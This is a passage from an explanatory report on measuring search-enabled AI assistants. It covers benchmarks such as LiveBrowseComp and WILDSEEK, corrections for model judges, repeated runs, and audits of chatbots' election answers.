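Search adds 25 points for both assistants, so an ordinary test would rate them equal. Assistant B gains 30 points when the tester supplies the page, so its main problem is finding or opening the right pages. Assistant A gains only 12 points from the page but 22 from the missing detail. A better search engine would help it little, and its developer should work on when it asks the user. Both assistants still miss 6% of the questions even with everything in the prompt. These errors come from misreading the page, faulty reasoning or mistakes in the answer key.

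The page in the third run has to cover every reading of the question. If the tester supplies a page about the fast service alone, it reveals which service the user meant, and part of the gain that should appear in the fourth run appears in the third. The missing detail can also improve the search queries, so it is useful to add a fifth run with live search and the detail but no page. Removing the ambiguity can have a large effect. On DiscoBench, it roughly doubled Gemini 3.1 Pro's score.

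As with revision, the tester should count the answers that search corrects and the ones it turns from right to wrong. If a gain of 25 points came from correcting 35 answers out of 100 and making 10 wrong, the assistant could improve by keeping more of its original answers that were right.

### Finding a fact or confirming a remembered one

The gain from search doesn't show whether the agent found the answer on a page or remembered a likely answer and searched only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) tried to separate these two cases.

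Models first answered questions without any tools. The questions came from BrowseComp, a 2025 collection that has become a standard test for search agents. Even without searching, MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of them right in at least one of four attempts. Its average accuracy per attempt was lower, and could have been as low as 14%, because $1-(1-0.14)^4\approx0.45$.

The researchers then let six models search a fixed collection of documents, after removing every document that supported the right answer. On average, the share of questions that the models got right at least once fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it. If the models had ignored the useless results, they would have kept the answers they remembered. The fall may partly reflect reasonable caution, since a user might prefer an agent that drops an answer it can't confirm. But the models also made poor use of good evidence. After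 retrieving a supporting document, four models used it within the next three steps less than a third of the time.

LiveBrowseComp has 335 human-written questions about little-known facts from the previous 90 days, such as software flaws, earthquakes and sports results. Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% correctly. The table shows the scores of six of the eleven models with search, averaged over four attempts.

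| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |

The drop is roughly 25–40 points according to the paper's abstract, but it ranges from 13.8 to 35.8 points in the full results for the eleven models. The new questions don't seem to be harder for people. Annotators who hadn't helped write them solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions they tried and 30% of the BrowseComp ones. This supports the view that remembered facts raised the models' scores on the older questions. With only 335 questions, chance could move a score by about 5 points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the top four models.

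Leaked answers, as well as remembered facts, can raise scores on an old test. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoBrowseComp* that some BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the public web, where later models can learn them in training and an agent might find them by searching. Their test has 400 English and 400 Chinese questions, which AI agents wrote using facts from 2026. In English, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with search and 9.0% without. GLM-5 scored 39.2% with search, compared with 62.0% on BrowseComp, and Qwen3.5-397B scored 42.0%, compared with 69.0%.

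A limit of 40 tool calls per question lowered some models' scores. At maximum reasoning effort, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored only 16.5%. At the next setting down, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%. The low score at maximum effort reflects how the model uses its calls more than whether it could find the answers. Some of the automatically written questions were also faulty. People checked 400 of them and found that 87.8% passed every quality test.

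### Why search can add almost nothing on everyday questions

In August, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *WILDSEEK*. They collected requests that people had sent to chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then had three newer models answer the factual ones with and without search. Software split each reply into claims, searched Google for evidence and scored the reply's factuality from 0 to 1.

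| Factuality | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 |

Only Gemini's improvement was statistically significant. The researchers tested only for improvement, so the study doesn't show whether Claude's fall was more than chance. But Amani and colleagues also found that search didn't make Claude Sonnet 4.6 more factual.

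These results fit with the large gains on LiveBrowseComp because the two sets of questions differ. The requests in WildSEEK include "Foods high in protein" and "When was the first child labor law passed?" Models can answer many such questions from memory, and factuality was already near 0.88, so search could improve it only a little. On LiveBrowseComp, models could answer almost nothing from memory, so nearly every correct answer depended on search.

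If a share $r$ of questions concerns facts newer than the model's training, the average gain from search is

$$r\,g_{\text{new}}+(1-r)\,g_{\text{old}},$$

where $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ are the gains on new and old facts. Suppose search adds 40 points on new facts, about what the best agents gained on LiveBrowseComp, and nothing on old ones. If 2% of the questions concern new facts, the average gain is 0.8 points, which would be hard to detect. If half do, the gain is 20 points. Neither average would help a developer whose users mostly ask about passport waiting times. The developer should report new and old facts separately.

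### When the grader is a model

People can't grade hundreds of thousands of replies, so most of these studies use a model as the judge. Suppose the judge flags 75% of bad replies and 5% of good ones. If one assistant actually fails 20% of the time, its measured failure rate is $0.2\times0.75+0.8\times0.05=19\%$. If another fails 10% of the time, its measured rate is 12%. The measured gap between them is 7 points, although the true gap is 10.

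If a sample of human grades shows how often the judge makes each mistake, a researcher can correct the result. With $s$ as the share of bad replies it catches and $f$ as the share of good ones it wrongly flags,

$$\text{true failure rate}=\frac{\text{reported rate}-f}{s-f}.$$

For the second assistant, this gives $(0.12-0.05)/(0.75-0.05)=10\%$. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes with every assistant, which is doubtful if the judge favours a certain style or shares one assistant's knowledge gaps.

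Ceron and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 222 replies. For problems such as flattery or advice without a needed warning, it caught 75% of the bad cases, and 87% of its flags were correct. Those figures don't cover the separate factuality scores. Judging is easier when the right answer is a single name or number, as in AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues compared several graders for that benchmark and chose a Gemini model because it agreed best with people. Judging is harder in HalluHard because it requires comparing long claims with sources.

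Some studies still use human raters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Using human raters avoids the errors that a model judge shares with the assistant it grades, but it's too expensive to repeat whenever a company updates a model.

### Changing pages and repeated runs

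Two tests of the same assistant can give different results because the web has changed between them. Freezing the documents makes a test repeatable, but it removes the changes that a live assistant has to cope with. LiveBrowseComp keeps archived snapshots of its benchmark and excludes facts likely to change during the 90-day window, such as a film's total earnings.

A search test that uses questions about recent facts also becomes partly a memory test once new models have trained on those facts. To deal with this, Wang and colleagues plan to run their questions without tools every year, remove those that most models can answer, and write new ones. For a developer comparing two versions of an assistant, the simplest protection is to run both on the same day and save every page they open.

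A system's answers can vary even when it retrieves the same pages, so it helps to repeat a test, especially a small one. Jackson and colleagues ran the 6,000-question AA-Omniscience ten times with a sample of models and found so little variation that they now run it once. A test with a few dozen questions needs many more runs.

An average can also hide instability that matters to users. Suppose one assistant answers the same 80% of questions correctly every day and always gets the rest wrong, while a second has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly each day. Both average 80% accuracy, but the second has only a 21% chance of answering a given question correctly seven days in a row, and a user who asks again tomorrow may get a different answer. A tester can detect this instability only by repeating the same questions.

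### Auditing products that people use

Full Fact's chatbot benchmark repeats the same questions every day to catch such instability. The charity's staff mark the replies by hand for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. In the first ten weeks, Full Fact found many reliable answers and a few clear failures of consistency. In one case, a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The benchmark's 22 questions can't establish a chatbot's overall error rate, but repeating them daily shows problems that a single large test would miss.

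Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false online claims both before and after it published fact-checks of those claims. A model can therefore still answer incorrectly when a fact-checker has published a correct page about the exact claim.

A much larger audit, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, covered voting information from seven products before the American midterm elections. The products included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The audit covered 151,872 answers, according to Gardner (2026) in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

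In October, 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR story. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

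Part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, which lets software send questions to the model directly. McQue describes how Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there, while the nonprofit reported comparable results on the web version. The American broadcaster VOA reported in 2024 that Meta and Google had raised a similar objection to an earlier study. The objection is reasonable in general, because a company can give its public product different instructions and search tools. The web results make it a weaker explanation for Claude's errors here, but an audit is more convincing if it tests the product people use.

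States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret a very low error rate. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's replies and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error about voting. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 replies. But Google had started to return lists of links without any text, which made up at least 79 of the 402 replies. Such a list can't contain a wrong deadline, so Google's error rate fell to zero partly because it answered fewer questions. The second round also covered three states instead of six.

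ChatGPT's replies in the second round were accurate but often incomplete. It left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, so a voter could get a list of real candidates without knowing that others were missing. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of all its replies.

The reported failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In an audit of four chatbots by the company Forum AI, 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The second figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a polling date is right.

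Even a clearly defined error rate should be compared with something. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion, told NPR that tests of AI tools should include existing search options, which were never perfectly neutral or useful either. For voting information, an auditor could have people look up the same deadlines with an ordinary search engine and count how many they get wrong.
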